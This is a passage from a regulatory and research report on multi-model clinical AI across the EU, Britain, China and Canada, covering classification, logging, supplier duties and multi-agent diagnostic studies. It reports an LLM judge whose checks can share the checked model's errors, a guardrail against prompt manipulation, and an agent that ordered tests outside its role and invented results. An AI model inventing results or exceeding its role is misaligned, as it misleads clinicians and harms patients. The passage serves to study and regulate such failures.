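A further exemption lets a manufacturer keep selling a product without meeting the high-risk rules if the first unit went on the market before 2 August 2028. The exemption ends when the manufacturer significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may matter for public hospitals. A tool with several models will probably lose the exemption sooner than a simple one, since its maker has more parts to replace.

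The device regulation is also under revision, and the European Commission proposed simpler rules on 16 December 2025. *Medical devices*, a briefing for members of the Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), explains that an evaluation had attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current rules. One clause of the proposal, reproduced in comments by the European doctors' body CPME (2026), would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, but almost none apply directly to those in Section B. Lawmakers instead write similar requirements into the laws for those products.

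In July 2026 lawmakers moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. The Commission's proposal would move devices to Section B too. The Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. According to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, the committee kept most of the Commission's text, with some changes. The dates in the table stand until the Parliament and the Council agree on a final version.

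### Which modules need a CE mark

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the member states' device authorities prepare joint guidance, covers modular software in MDCG 2019-11, which it revised in June 2025. The guidance is final but not binding. In this guidance, a module is a part of the software that corresponds to an application for the user, so one module may contain several components.

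Only modules with a medical purpose must meet the device regulation and carry a CE mark. The manufacturer must identify the boundaries between modules based on each module's intended use.

A hospital program might have four modules: an appointment book, a library of guidelines and drug leaflets, a kidney-function calculator, and a dosing assistant. The assistant is a language model that searches the library and recommends a dose for a particular patient. Under the MDCG's test, software is a device if it does more than store, transmit or simply search data, works for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. Of the four modules, only the calculator and the assistant meet this test.

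Whether the search component is part of the device is harder to decide. The search only retrieves a document when a doctor uses it to look up a leaflet, but when the assistant runs the same search, the result determines what dose it recommends. The manufacturer might want to leave the search outside the device so that it could change the component freely, but this would be hard to defend because the assistant can't serve its medical purpose without the search. The MDCG also does not count a search as "simple" if it interprets what it finds, for instance by identifying medical findings in a patient's records.

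The boundary resembles the one the FDA draws between device and non-device functions.

### How the class is set

For software that supports diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 of the device regulation sets the class by the harm that a decision could cause:

- **Class III:** death or an irreversible decline in health
- **Class IIb:** a serious decline in health, or surgery
- **Class IIa:** all other decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

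If several rules fit one device, the strictest applies, so a manufacturer that sells the calculator and the assistant as a single device must put both in the assistant's class. If the manufacturer sells them separately, each can have its own class, but software that drives or influences another device takes the class of that device. Because the calculator provides input to the assistant, selling it separately might not lower the calculator's class.

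The assistant's class is also debatable. Because a wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill, a literal reading of Rule 11 puts the assistant in class III. But in its guidance, the MDCG also considers how much weight the information carries. Under its indicative table, software that guides treatment in a critical situation without directly deciding it can be class IIb.

The device's class then determines whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, because those rules cover only devices that need a notified body. They do not apply to a class I AI device whose manufacturer can declare conformity without one. Any reform that moved software from class IIa to class I would therefore also remove the AI Act's log and supplier duties for that software.

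How EU law treats AI built into a larger product depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council narrowed this term in 2026, excluding AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger health. For example, a model in an eye camera that rejects blurred photographs probably counts as a safety component, even if the manufacturer calls it quality control, because a fault could let through unreadable photographs and lead to missed disease.

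### When products work together

If a manufacturer intends its device for use with other devices or equipment, Annex I of the device regulation requires "the whole combination, including the connection system" to be safe. The combination must not impair the performance of the devices in it, and the manufacturer must state any restrictions on its use, either on the label or in the instructions. The MDCG applies the same duty to modules. A manufacturer that places the library outside the device must still show that the assistant works safely with it.

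The wording about the connection matters because two correct modules can produce a wrong result together. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and 140 micromoles per litre is about 1.58 milligrams per decilitre. If the laboratory system sends "1.58" without a unit and the assistant interprets the number as micromoles per litre, it will treat poor kidney function as excellent. Testing the two modules separately would not find this error.

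A different rule, Article 22, covers companies that assemble other firms' products and sell them as a "system" or "procedure pack". If every device in the set has a CE mark and the company uses each one as its manufacturer intended, the company only has to draw up a statement declaring that it checked the products' compatibility, passed on the manufacturers' information to users, and carried out suitable internal monitoring, verification and validation. The set gets no CE mark of its own, and no notified body has to assess it.

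This leaves a gap for parallel detectors, whose false alarms add up. A company could combine ten CE-marked detectors under Article 22 without an outside body asking what share of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm. The company must validate the combination, which gives it a reason to calculate that share, but Article 22 does not mention combined accuracy.

The easier route is not available if the set includes a device without a CE mark, or if the combination does not fit the products' original purposes. The law then treats the whole set as a new device and the company that assembled it as the manufacturer. For example, a company that adds its own language model to turn the ten results into a diagnosis would need a full conformity assessment. Article 22 applies to sets that a company places on the market, so it does not cover a hospital that connects products for its own use.

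### What the AI Act adds to the technical file

In June 2025 the MDCG and the AI Board, which represents the member states on the AI Act, published MDCG 2025-6, a question-and-answer document on how the two laws apply together. The guidance is final but not binding, and it predates the 2026 amendments, so the deadlines it gives for devices are outdated. A manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws and build the AI Act's requirements into its existing quality system.

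From 2 August 2028, that documentation must cover the tool's internal structure. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to explain how the software components "build on or feed into each other". The manufacturer must also describe any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies, and how it used, integrated or modified them. For the dosing assistant, the file would have to show that the search component chooses the passages, that the language model sees only those passages, and that a separate tool converts units.

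The manufacturer must include its validation and testing procedures, the measures of accuracy it used, and dated, signed test reports. Neither law expressly requires each model in a device to be tested separately on patients. These requirements are close to the FDA's draft advice, which also calls for a full description of the parts and for the main evidence to be on the finished product, but Annex IV will be binding.

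A notified body will check compliance with the AI Act as part of the ordinary device assessment. Existing notified bodies for devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for the technologies a body is competent to assess, with separate codes for image-processing systems, generative AI, and emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". An agentic tool that reads scans and writes reports could involve all three, and its manufacturer may have trouble finding a body competent in all of them.

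### What suppliers must provide

Device law requires the manufacturer to control its suppliers but places no duty on them, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act places duties on both. From 2 August 2028, the manufacturer of a high-risk device and the supplier of any AI model, tool, service or component in it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act.

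The rule covers an ordinary nodule detector as well as a rented language model. Article 25 does not expressly require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. But a manufacturer cannot keep its technical file correct if a component changes without its knowledge, so there is a good case that the agreement must require notice.

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added breaches of the rule to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller companies). The fines apply to "providers and operators", terms the Act defines. A firm that sells only a narrow detection model for use in other companies' products may be neither, in which case only the manufacturer would risk a fine.

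Open-source components are exempt from the written agreement requirement, but open-source general-purpose models are not. This creates a practical problem for a manufacturer that downloads such a model from a public website, because its only written terms may be a standard licence, which is unlikely to promise technical help.

Under a related rule, a company that turns somebody else's general AI product into a medical one takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that bars medical use in its terms would therefore not have to supply any of these to the device manufacturer under this rule.

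Article 53 already applies to suppliers of general-purpose models, whether or not their customers make medical devices. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The minimum list includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses that its supplier forbids
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the type and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
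- the kind of data used in training, where the data came from, and how the supplier selected it.

Suppliers of most open-source models do not have to provide this information. If complete, it would give a company several of the details it lacks when describing a rented model to a regulator. It would not show how often the model misreads a drug leaflet, so the maker of the dosing assistant still has to test that itself.

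### Planned changes and monitoring

From 2 August 2028, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment. The AI Act's definition excludes changes that the manufacturer planned in the initial assessment. If the dosing assistant's file sets out how the company will test and install the supplier's next language model, switching to that model might not count as a substantial modification.

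This raises two problems. First, the more specific exemption, in Article 43, mentions only systems that continue to learn after release, so it does not clearly cover a locked model that the company replaces with another. Second, device law has its own rules about which changes a notified body must approve, and it does not yet have an equivalent of the US change plans. A change could therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still need approval under the device regulation. The Commission's device reform would introduce such plans.

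Since 2021, device law has required manufacturers to have a monitoring plan and actively collect evidence. They must also write periodic safety reports, at least yearly for class IIb and III devices and at least every two years for class IIa. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires them, where relevant, to analyse how their product interacts with other AI systems, which is important for combined systems.

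Suppose another company's AI program listens to consultations and fills in the patient's age and weight, which the dosing assistant then uses. After an update, the program starts leaving the weight blank, and the assistant's advice gets worse even though the assistant has not changed. A manufacturer that monitored only its own software could miss the cause. Article 72 would require the manufacturer to examine the interaction between the two, although the article's wording fits a separate product better than two models inside the same device.

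The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Manufacturers can add the new elements to the plan they already have under device law.

### Reconstructing one answer

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after release, and supervise its operation.

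On 5 March 2029 a doctor asks the dosing assistant about apixaban, a blood thinner, for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The patient is 81, weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine of 140 micromoles per litre. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, or 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 133 or more. This patient meets the age and creatinine conditions, but the assistant recommends 5 mg. The doctor prescribes it, and in April the patient has a serious bleed.

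The wrong answer has several possible causes. The doctor may have typed 18 instead of 81. The search may have found the paragraph on the usual dose and missed the one on exceptions. The unit converter may have returned 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, just under the threshold of 1.5, instead of 1.58. Or the language model may have received all the right information and failed to use it. Each cause needs a different correction, and the answer alone does not show which one is responsible.

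| Record | What it could show here | Required or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of events | When the assistant ran, and any error it detected | Required from 2 August 2028, but with no list of fields for medical devices |
| Question and patient data | Whether the doctor typed the wrong age | Good practice |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether a recent update changed the answer | Manufacturer must document the versions it releases; linking them to each answer is good practice |
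| Version of the document index | Whether the library held the current leaflet | Good practice |
| Passages retrieved | Whether the paragraph on exceptions reached the model | Good practice |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Whether the unit converter failed | Good practice |
| Settings | How many passages the search could return, and how much randomness the model used | Good practice for each answer |
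| Answer displayed | What the doctor actually read | Good practice |
| Clinician's action | Whether the doctor followed the advice | Good practice for the tool; national rules on medical records usually cover the prescription |

In this table, "prompt" means the fixed instructions that the manufacturer gives the language model. The program adds the doctor's question to these instructions. A small change to the instructions can alter the answers as much as a new model can.

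The "good practice" label may understate what a court or notified body would expect. A log that records only starting times does little to help identify dangerous answers, which is one of the purposes in Article 12, so a manufacturer could have to record some of the other items to meet the general duty. However, lawmakers didn't list specific items for medicine, as they did for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For those systems, the Act requires a record of the database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

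Rerunning the assistant is a poor substitute for keeping these records. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time somebody investigates. The manufacturer therefore needs to keep the original answer and the passages used to produce it.

Manufacturers and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. In this case the six months end on 5 September 2029, so the records may be gone if the patient complains in November. Six months would often be too short for a dispute under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and generally gives people three years to claim after they learn of the damage, the defect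 and who is responsible.

Keeping logs longer increases the risk to privacy. The doctor's question contains health data, and free text may include a name. Even the list of retrieved passages can reveal a diagnosis, for example if they all concern HIV treatment. An employer could use the record of what the doctor did next to monitor staff. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, binding since 25 May 2018, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

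A manufacturer can reduce this conflict by separating the records. It can keep versions, settings and old copies of the document index for years, because these contain no patient data as long as the index holds only published documents. The hospital can keep the question, tool inputs and answer in the patient's record, under its existing access controls, with a code that links them to the manufacturer's log. An investigator would then need both sets of records, but a breach of the manufacturer's servers would expose fewer patients.

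Press reports describe Prof. Valmed, a German assistant that answers doctors' questions from a collection of medical documents, as a CE-marked class IIb device. If they are right, a language model has already passed the European conformity assessment for medical devices. The mark would not mean that the product meets Article 12, because no medical device has to comply with that article before August 2028. A hospital that wants to reconstruct the assistant's answers would have to ask what the company records and write the records it needs into the contract.

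### One set of rules or two

Manufacturers object that the AI Act repeats much of what device law already demands. Both laws require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after release, but with different definitions and different tests for when a change needs a new assessment. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, supported the Parliament's negotiating position of March 2026 and argued that the position did not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for devices.

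People outside the industry share some of these complaints. Speakers at a conference in Barcelona asked for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products (RAPS, *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal scholar's criticism of the AI Act as a whole, calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly bought time.

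On the other side, CPME wants further guidance for industry "without changing current frameworks", because it values stable legislation. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those tests, and MedTech Europe's members would save money without them. The European Parliament and Council took the view in July that the AI Act complements device law by addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

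For combined systems, the objection is strongest on risk management and quality systems, where the two laws largely overlap. It is weak on event logs and suppliers, where dropping the duties would remove protections that device law does not replace. Device law has no comparable duty to record events automatically, and it does not bind the company that supplies a model.

Lawmakers have already created a way to remove real duplication between the AI Act and device law without moving devices out of Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law and other product laws protect people at least as well as particular AI Act requirements, so that it can limit those requirements. This power covers the requirements for event logs and supplier agreements, but those should be difficult to limit because the other laws must protect people at least as well. The Commission must also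 publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplicate work.

Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, nevertheless expected lawmakers to settle the overlap mainly through the device reform. When lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, they told the Commission to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements, including event logs, and its rules on keeping logs and on monitoring. They did not include Article 25. If they treated medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have to build in event logs, but their suppliers would no longer have to sign an agreement to help them. Article 53 would still apply to general-purpose models in any product, but it would not help a manufacturer that buys a detector that is not a general-purpose model.

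## What Britain, China and Canada ask of systems with several algorithms

Britain, China and Canada regulate clinical AI under their general medical device laws and leave most of the detail about models to non-binding documents. China is the most specific about paperwork and expects a research report for each algorithm or combination of algorithms. Canada's advice covers the device as a whole. In Britain, the most useful evidence comes from a programme that tests real products while the regulator is still working out the rules.

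### How the AI Airlock works

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, opened the AI Airlock in 2024 as a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test their products with the regulator and outside experts. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes three settings. In workshops, regulators, clinicians and engineers discuss how the rules apply to a product. In virtual tests, they put questions to the software and inspect how it works. In real-world tests, the software runs alongside doctors, but nobody uses its output to make decisions about patients.

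Forty companies applied for the AI Airlock pilot and four completed it. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven more products, tested or discussed between April 2025 and March 2026. A third phase has funding for three years. The MHRA says that neither the pilot report nor the Phase 2 report is formal guidance. The binding law is still the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which Parliament has amended with stricter rules on monitoring after release.

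### SmartGuideline: a language model with a guideline library

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer doctors' questions. Its retrieval component searches a structured library of guidance from NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. The library also includes some entries from the British National Formulary, the standard British reference on medicines.

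AutoMedica compared the tool with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Doctors received random clinical questions and answered them with one system or the other, without knowing which. Evaluators checked the outputs by hand for hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the source does not support, and it counts as "major" if it could influence diagnosis or treatment. An omission is a failure to answer, including a reply that there is not enough information when the library contains it.

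| Test | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early version | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version's omissions had two main causes. Many questions were about drugs, but the library contained only NICE guidelines, and strict safety rules made the tool handle unfamiliar wording poorly. Adding the drug data helped a lot, but the wording problem remained. The later version could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

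AutoMedica also submitted 1,000 questions ten times each to see whether the answers changed. The answers scored 94% and 97% on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning, and they differed mostly in phrasing.

### What the error counts leave out

SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, which is a good result, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its hallucination rate is still about 0.8%. At that rate, a hospital whose doctors asked 1,000 questions a week would get about eight hallucinations a week.

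A bigger problem is that "omission" covers missing answers but not incomplete ones. If the search missed the paragraph on exceptions, as in the apixaban example, the language model would give the usual dose, which the retrieved passage supports. AutoMedica's definition would not count this as an omission, and an evaluator might not call it a hallucination either. It would count as an error in a plain accuracy rate. The study named accuracy as its main measure of efficacy, but the published results do not include a figure for it. The consistency scores have a similar weakness, because an automatic measure could rate two long answers as almost identical when they differ only in "2.5 mg" and "5 mg".

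The study also scored clinical risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, which gave SmartGuideline 2 and GPT-4o 9. SmartGuideline's low score rests on the assumption that an omission is harmless because the doctor receives no information to act on. That is reasonable if the doctor then opens the guideline, but less so if a busy doctor relies on memory.

The comparison was between two complete systems, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the search. Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, 12 involved information that was correct but did not match the source material, a measure that puts a chatbot without the library at a disadvantage. AutoMedica could isolate the search's effect by running its own language model with and without it, and counting how often the right passage reaches the model.

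The MHRA concluded that guidance should encourage retrieval-augmented generation as a safety measure. It considers the existing standards for risk management and software a sound foundation, but says manufacturers need more advice on validating software whose answers vary. It also wants guidance to stress reporting after release, because hallucinations may be too rare to appear in pre-release tests. Britain already has reporting systems for users and manufacturers, but the pilot found that neither group uses them enough.

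Another participant, OncoFlow, addressed the traceability of outputs. It prepares information on cancer patients for the meetings where specialists agree on treatment. It logged its recommendations, users' interactions and the source documents, each with a unique identifier. An investigator could use such a log to find which document a recommendation was based on, but would also need the component versions and settings to reconstruct the recommendation.

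### When one model checks another

Some companies use a second language model to find the first one's errors. The pilot tested this idea with Philips, which generated 4,000 synthetic radiology reports and used a language model as a "judge" to score the short conclusions written from such reports. Two radiologists each reviewed the judge's scores for the same 70 reports, making 140 assessments in total. They agreed with the accuracy score in 105 assessments and the completeness score in 91. The judge also gave higher scores to conclusions that contained recommendations, even when the recommendations were inappropriate.

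When one model checks another, both may make the same errors, a danger the MHRA calls "circularity". If a model gets 5% of its summaries wrong and the checker catches 80% of those, 1% of summaries are still wrong. If the checker tends to make the same errors as the model and catches only 20%, the figure is 4%. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the checker's catch rate on the errors the first model actually makes, rather than on random errors.

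### Guardrails that work in the laboratory

In the second phase, a component of TORTUS passed its own test but made little difference to the product. TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It has one component to remove hallucinated content and another to stop users from manipulating the language model into doing other tasks. Both worked in offline tests. In real consultations the first still worked, but the second had no significant effect because doctors were not trying to manipulate the software.

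Without active guardrails, about 39% of real notes showed signs of content outside the product's intended purpose, such as clinical advice. With the guardrails on, 20% did, and most of the improvement presumably came from the first component. The remaining cases matter legally as well as clinically, because a note-taking program that starts to suggest diagnoses may become a medical device or move into a higher risk class.

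Combining features that are harmless on their own can also make a product a medical device. Numan, which runs a weight-loss service, brought a conversational product to a workshop. Participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but began to see the product as a medical device when it combined clinician-reviewed blood results, a long-term memory of the patient and condition-specific advice. The MHRA recommends that manufacturers periodically review how features interact instead of assessing each addition separately.

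### Replacing the language model under a plan

NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. Its developers wrote a predetermined change control plan for the Airlock that covers changes to the prompts, the reference data, the monitoring settings and the foundation model, but UpDoc's American plan does not allow for a new language model.

Each type of change has its own trigger, evidence and human sign-off. The developers monitor the hallucination rate, the completeness of the summaries and how well the source records support them. A new version must pass tests on the same measures before release. Replacing the foundation model may be a minor change if the new model belongs to the same family, or a major one if it reasons differently.

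This is a sensible way to connect monitoring with updates, but it depends on developers knowing that a change has happened. Participants in the Airlock reported that outside foundation models can change in ways that are hard to tie to a single event. British law also had no formal provisions for such plans during the tests. Draft regulations published in 2026 include them, but only for products that an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, must assess.

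Monitoring the models is not enough if people start to use them differently. In the pilot, Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a system that monitors other companies' AI in hospitals. The test covered 180 reports at two hospitals and showed that staff at one of them relied too heavily on the AI, partly because of tiredness and time pressure. Checking only the model's accuracy would have missed this. The MHRA now recommends that manufacturers who count on human review as a safeguard also watch for signs that it is weakening, such as shorter review times.

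### What the national commission recommends

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its proposals for a new framework on 10 September. The commission is an independent adviser, so its recommendations are not binding, and the government has not yet published its response.

The commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, then gain fuller authorisation if it performed well. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public way to look up safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

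HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state which risk controls each side is responsible for. It also reports that many AI products are on the market as class I devices based only on the manufacturer's own declaration, although some may need more oversight.

Staged authorisation would suit combined systems well, because problems such as the ineffective TORTUS guardrail appear only in real use. Its weak point is supervision. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in practice, and workshop participants warned that users check a reliable product less carefully as they come to trust it. A tool could therefore pass its trial period partly because doctors were no longer checking closely for mistakes.

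### China: a research report for each algorithm or combination

China's main document is the *Guidelines for Registration Review of AI Medical Devices*. The Center for Medical Device Evaluation, the national regulator's technical review body, issued it on 9 March 2022, according to Zhou's *Analysis of China’s Guidelines for Registration Review of AI Medical Devices*. It is final guidance for applicants and reviewers, not binding law.

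The guideline calls for an algorithm research report on each AI algorithm or combination of algorithms. The report covers:

- basic information, such as the algorithm's structure, inputs and outputs
- risk management and the written requirements
- quality control of the data, and training
- verification and validation
- a traceability analysis that links requirements, design, code, tests and risks.

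The last item provides design traceability but not output traceability.

The word "combination" gives manufacturers some choice. A company whose models work in a fixed chain could reasonably submit one report on the chain, while one that sells unrelated detectors in a single package would probably need several. A single report should still explain what each model does, because it has to cover structure, training and requirements. The FDA requests a similar description of every model in its draft.

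A companion guideline on device software, also non-binding and from 2022, has a category for ready-made software, which includes finished products and outsourced work. A model bought from a supplier appears to belong in this category. The manufacturer would probably still have to supply the algorithm research report or justify any part it could not complete. This would be difficult if the supplier kept its training data secret.

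In China, a change to the algorithm itself, its structure or its processing flow normally counts as a major update. Retraining on additional data counts as major only if it changes performance by a statistically significant amount. Rearranging the models in a combined system can therefore be a major update even if every model stays the same.

The 2022 guideline also has a wider scope, covering both software that advises clinicians and software that only outlines or measures structures in an image. The 2019 document on deep learning, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, applied in full only to the first kind, though developers of the second could use it as a reference.

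The regulator has since issued advice for particular products. *磁共振成像系统人工智能软件功能审评要点*, which covers AI functions in MRI scanners, treats software that runs on the scanner and is registered with it as a component of the whole system. This document is also not binding, and manufacturers may use other methods if they supply detailed research and verification data.

### Canada: advice for the device as a whole

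Health Canada published its *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* in February 2025. The guidance is final but non-binding, and it covers applications for class II, III and IV devices, the three highest of Canada's four risk classes. The binding requirements are in the Medical Devices Regulations.

The guidance applies to a device that uses machine learning "in part or in whole" to achieve its medical purpose. A product that combines two models with a fixed rule is therefore one machine-learning device, and the manufacturer makes one application covering design, risk management, data, training, testing, clinical validation and information for users. The application has no equivalent of China's separate report for each algorithm. A manufacturer would still find it hard to describe the design or the risks properly without explaining how the models depend on each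 other.

Health Canada also expects a description of how the company will monitor performance after release. As part of this work, the regulations require manufacturers to report serious incidents and to write summary reports on a device's safety and effectiveness, every year for classes III and IV and every two years for class II. These duties apply to the device as a whole, so a company could meet them without tracking each model.

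Canada also accepts predetermined change control plans, with the same three parts as American ones.

### One product under three regulators

A program for chest CT scans might use a segmentation model to outline a lung nodule and a classifier to predict from the outlined area whether the nodule is cancer. Developers often measure how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the expert marks 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900 of them and nothing else, the score is 1,800 ÷ 1,900, or 94.7%.

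That would pass many tests. But if the missing 100 pixels are the nodule's spiky edge, a common sign of cancer, the classifier never receives it. The classifier might also have passed its own test if the developers used outlines drawn by experts. Only testing the classifier on the segmentation model's actual outlines would reveal the problem.

None of the three regulators has published a rule for this exact product, so the table is largely inference from their general documents.

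| | Britain | China | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | One technical file for the device (inferred) | An algorithm research report, probably one for the pair, inside the wider software file (partly inferred) | One licence application that describes both models (inferred) |
| Test of each model | Likely as part of software verification (inferred) | Separate results for the outline and the classification (inferred) | Likely where needed to explain the design and its risks (inferred) |
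| Test of the whole | Expected, ideally in realistic use, as the Airlock reports recommend | Validation of the combination for its intended use (inferred) | Testing and clinical validation of the device (stated in general terms) |
| After release | Binding duty to monitor the device; watching each model is good practice | General duties on the device; major updates need a new review | Binding incident and summary reports; monitoring plan recommended |

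The Chinese entry on separate results has some support in practice. For lung-nodule software, Chinese reviewers expect the manufacturer to specify detection, classification, segmentation and measurement as separate functions, and to state the image quality the software needs. A company that prepared its evidence for China would therefore have much of what British and Canadian reviewers might ask for about the individual models, but it would still need to show them that the finished program works for patients in their countries.

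The three countries differ more when the company replaces the classifier with one from another supplier. China would normally treat this as a major update. In Canada, a significant change to a class III or IV device needs an amended licence unless an authorised plan covers it. In Britain, the company would have to decide with its approved body whether the change is significant, using guidance that the MHRA itself describes as fragmented and dated.

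## Research systems in which several AI agents make a diagnosis together

Replacing one component of a diagnostic system with a better one from another supplier may not improve the system. Researchers at Stanford built a system entirely from the models that had scored best at each task, and it did worse than almost every other combination they tried.

In this field, an agent is usually a language model with its own instructions and task. These research systems are not authorised devices, but experiments on them provide some of the most direct evidence on whether good components make a good combined system.

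### A system built from the best parts

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used the records of 2,400 real patients who had gone to a Boston emergency department with severe abdominal pain. Each had one of four diseases: appendicitis (957 patients), an inflamed gallbladder (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (257). The researchers divided the diagnostic work into three tasks:

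- **Gathering information:** choosing which physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans to request
- **Interpretation:** labelling each laboratory result high, normal or low
- **Diagnosis:** ranking the most likely diseases.

A simple orchestrator ran the agents in a fixed order, and another language model fetched the requested results from the patient's record.

The researchers first tested eight models on 1,190 patients, with each model doing all three tasks alone. GPT-4o was best at gathering information, on a measure that gave higher scores for following guidelines with few tests. GPT-4.1 was best at interpretation, with 85.4% of results labelled correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was best at diagnosis, with 78.0% correct. They combined these three models into a system called "Best of Breed" and compared it with 25 other multi-agent systems and the eight single models on another 1,190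 patients.

Best of Breed ranked the correct disease first for 67.7% of patients. The best system did so for 77.4%, or 116 more patients. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to gather and interpret the information and GPT-4o to make the diagnosis. Best of Breed beat only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and one of the eight single models.

The researchers picked the top system by its results on the same patients, so luck may have raised its score slightly. That luck cannot explain why 22 other multi-agent systems also beat Best of Breed.

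### Was it the parts or the way they fitted together?

Bedi and colleagues blame the flow of information between the agents. For 84 patients, GPT-4o stopped gathering information too early, often without a scan needed to recognise pancreatitis. Gemini was supposed only to make the diagnosis, but it tried to order tests in 165 cases (13.9%) and invented test results just as often. The top system invented results in only five cases.

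The researchers suggest that some information gets lost between models because they present and read it differently. Their detailed results also point to a simpler cause, which is the use of GPT-4o to gather information. In this table, coverage is the share of guideline-recommended types of examination, test and scan that the system requested.

| Gathers information | Interprets | Diagnoses | Coverage | Correct |
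|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 71% | 77.39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 75.88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 73.19% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | 46% | 71.85% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 70.59% |
| GPT-4o (Best of Breed) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 67.65% |

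Replacing only GPT-4o with Claude raised Best of Breed's accuracy from 67.65% to 73.19% and closed more than half of the gap to the top system. The researchers had required coverage above 50%, and GPT-4o's was 64% when they chose it. Inside Best of Breed its coverage was 46%, which would have failed the requirement.

Performance also depended on which agents worked together. Gemini was better at diagnosis than Llama or Claude when each worked alone, but worse than both when it had to rely on information GPT-4o had gathered. It seems to have handled missing information badly, which mattered less when it gathered the information itself.

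The evidence that mixing models is harmful in general is weaker. Systems with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.8% for those with two, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o may also explain much of the difference, because four of the six systems with three different models used it to gather information, compared with two of the 12 systems with two.

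The study was also limited to patients from one hospital who had one of four diseases, so it can't show how the systems would handle a patient with a different condition. The orchestrator was basic and did not let the diagnosing agent request another test. Allowing such requests might have prevented some of the invented results. The models used are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

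The label "best" may also be misleading, because the measure used to choose the information gatherer had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy across all the systems (−0.06). The study therefore shows that a manufacturer can choose components by the wrong measure, and that a component can behave differently in a new system. It doesn't show that better components generally make worse systems.

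### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

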